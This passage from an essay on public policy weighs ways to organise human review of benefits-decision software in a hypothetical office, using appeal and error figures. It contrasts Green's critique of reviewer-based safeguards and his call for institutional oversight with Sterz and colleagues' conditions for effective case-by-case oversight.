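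The office could also choose which files a person reads based on how uncertain the software is. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called conformal prediction, in which the software produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The software decides if the set has only one answer, and a person picks from the set if it has several. On certain tasks, restricting the person to these answers made the joint decisions more accurate. In a benefits office, however, this method would leave every confident refusal unread, so it would be better to review the uncertain grants in addition to the 480 refusals than instead of them.

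### Automation with explanation and appeal

The managers might instead conclude that the review adds so little that they should admit the process is automated. Similarly, the EDPS paper recommends that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, an organisation should start by presuming that the system is deciding and design its oversight accordingly.

This option is candid, and it gives caseworkers more time for each person who appeals. If one in ten refused claimants appeals, the office receives 48 appeals a day. Its 12 caseworkers could spend 90 minutes on each, thirty times what any claimant gets now. The claimant takes part and can supply facts that are not in any file, but she first needs an explanation she can use. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the Dutch regulator's view is that an explanation is meant to let people check the data, ask for human intervention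 and challenge the decision. "Your claim did not meet the criteria" doesn't help her do any of these. If the office tells her "we counted 1,900 euros of income from an employer in March", she can answer that she left that job in February.

But 90 minutes of attention for 48 people does not help the other 432. If people with wrong refusals appeal as often as everyone else, about four of the 38 will do so, and 34 wrong refusals will stand even if every appeal reaches the right result. That is no better than the present review. If three in ten of them appealed, the office would still correct only half as many wrong refusals as it would by reading them all. A claimant may not know that she can appeal, may assume that the computer is right, or may be too ill to fill in another form, and that illness can be the reason she needs the benefit. Appeals also leave wrong grants uncorrected, because nobody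 appeals against them.

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, adds that review after the decision puts the burden on people already harmed, and that a remedy can be slow. He also doubts that the reviewer will do any better then, because people tend to judge algorithms badly at any stage. That objection is weaker here, because a caseworker with 90 minutes and the claimant on the phone can learn much more than one with three minutes and a file.

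The office can use successful appeals to help people who never appealed. If a claimant proves that the software counted income from a job she had left, staff can search for everyone refused because of a similar record and reopen those cases. *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper's commentary on the EDPS checklist, recommends that repeated successful appeals lead to repairs as well as individual corrections. This method finds only the types of error that someone has contested, so the office would still need to decide a random sample of refusals again from scratch.

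### Stopping, wholly or in part

The case for giving up the software is strongest if staff would make better decisions without it, which the audit hasn't tested. If they would decide 12% of claims wrongly on their own, giving it up would make decisions worse, but if they would get only 3% wrong, the software has been more than doubling the office's errors. Even then, the office would need 60 caseworkers to return to the old way of working. With only 12, it would build up a queue of unanswered claims, which would also do harm.

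A partial stop may be more realistic. Suppose 24 of the 48 errors in the auditor's sample concerned self-employed people, who made up 60 of the 600 cases. The software would be wrong in 40% of their cases and 4.4% of everyone else's. The office could decide the 144 self-employed claims a day without the software, which would take 36 hours at 15 minutes each. If the software would have recommended refusing a third of those claims, 432 recommended refusals would remain, and reading and correcting them would take about 31 hours. The total of about 67 hours fits into the 72 the office already has.

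On these figures, that combination is the best choice for an office that can't hire. It assigns people to the cases where the software is weakest and where its errors harm claimants most. It works only where the law permits the automated grants. An office that can hire eight more people should first use the trial to find out whether extra time helps.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

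Most of these options try to make human review work, but Green argues that lawmakers should stop relying on it as the main safeguard. He surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies on government algorithms from around the world. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise that people keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

Green argues that these policies share two flaws. The first is that people can't do what the policies expect of them. A rule against solely automated decisions doesn't affect most controversial public algorithms, because a person already makes the final decision. Giving people discretion often makes decisions worse, since they reject good advice and accept bad advice. Requiring their involvement to be "meaningful" doesn't help if its usual elements, such as the authority to override and an explanation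 of the output, fail to improve decisions. Green thinks these failures should be expected. Agencies buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making their own.

The other flaw is that the policies make bad systems look acceptable. When Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk tool called COMPAS in sentencing, it relied on their discretion to guard against the tool's errors, and upheld the sentence in that case because the judge would have imposed it without the tool. Green finds this reasoning circular, because the tool is pointless unless it changes some sentences, and then it has to be good enough to do so. He argues that policymakers who don't trust an algorithm without many overrides should improve it or stop using it.

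A human reviewer is also convenient to blame. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work and disciplined staff, even though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers were at fault, but he and the suppliers had chosen to give them such a system. In the benefits office, the equivalent would be disciplining a caseworker for missing an error in a file she had no time to read.

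Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it must justify in writing that the algorithm suits the decision. Green rules out some uses altogether, however accurate the software. For the others, how far the agency may rely on the algorithm depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Applying an income limit fixed by law needs little discretion, so a well-tested algorithm might do it almost alone. Deciding whether to grant a hardship payment needs a lot, so people should decide, using an algorithm only if rigorous research shows that it helps. If staff will oversee the algorithm, the agency must show by experiment that people can do this, testing laypeople first and then practitioners. It must also plan to keep monitoring the staff.

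The agency then publishes its justification, and the public or a democratically accountable body has to approve it. Green's model for cities is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology.

The main attraction of this approach is that it puts responsibility on the people who choose the system. But institutions can rubber-stamp decisions too. When England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, it had an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS paper, the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. A council that receives a 200-page report a week before the vote may have too little time to examine it properly, much like a caseworker with three minutes to decide. Approval in advance also can't catch a fault that later appears in one claimant's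 records.

### Can case-by-case review work?

Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed, because operators have sometimes caught a system's errors. They argue that oversight works when the overseer has the power to change the result, enough knowledge of the situation, control over her own actions, and intentions that fit the role. The conditions for effective oversight in the EDPS paper come from this work.

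They add that three of these conditions also make a person morally responsible: the power to change the result, enough knowledge of the situation and control over one's own actions. If that is right, the caseworkers in the invented office are not to blame for most of the errors they pass, because nobody can learn enough in three minutes about a file that needs four. The argument therefore supports Green's complaint about scapegoats but counts against his pessimism. An employer can hold reviewers responsible only to the extent that it has given them the means to do the job.

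The evidence from real reviewers fits this conditional view better than the general claim that people can't oversee algorithms. The knee clinicians made up for the software's errors, and so, in part, did the Allegheny screeners, whom Green mentions as an exception. But most of the bail judges that Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm. Green could fairly answer that the conditions seldom hold in a busy public office, and that the laws he surveyed let agencies assume they do.

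The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what an agency may do before it has evidence that human oversight works. Green doesn't want to remove people from these decisions, and he accepts oversight where experiments support it. But he would make an agency wait for that evidence, while most of the policies he surveyed let it install the system, appoint a reviewer and find out later whether the arrangement works.

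Gaube and colleagues offer a way to combine the two approaches. They distinguish three kinds of oversight. In real-time oversight, people check single outputs. In systemic oversight, they study results over many cases and redesign or retrain the system. In compliance oversight, they enforce rules and contracts. A caseworker who corrects one claimant's income is doing real-time oversight. Someone doing systemic oversight can notice that half of the errors concern the self-employed, which no caseworker could see from her own 120 files.

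The benefits office could have met Green's demand for evidence with the quiet-room test, which used 200 files and took less than 18 hours of staff time. If the office had run the test before buying the software, it would have known that its caseworkers needed more than four minutes per case, and that even with more time they would miss about four errors in ten.
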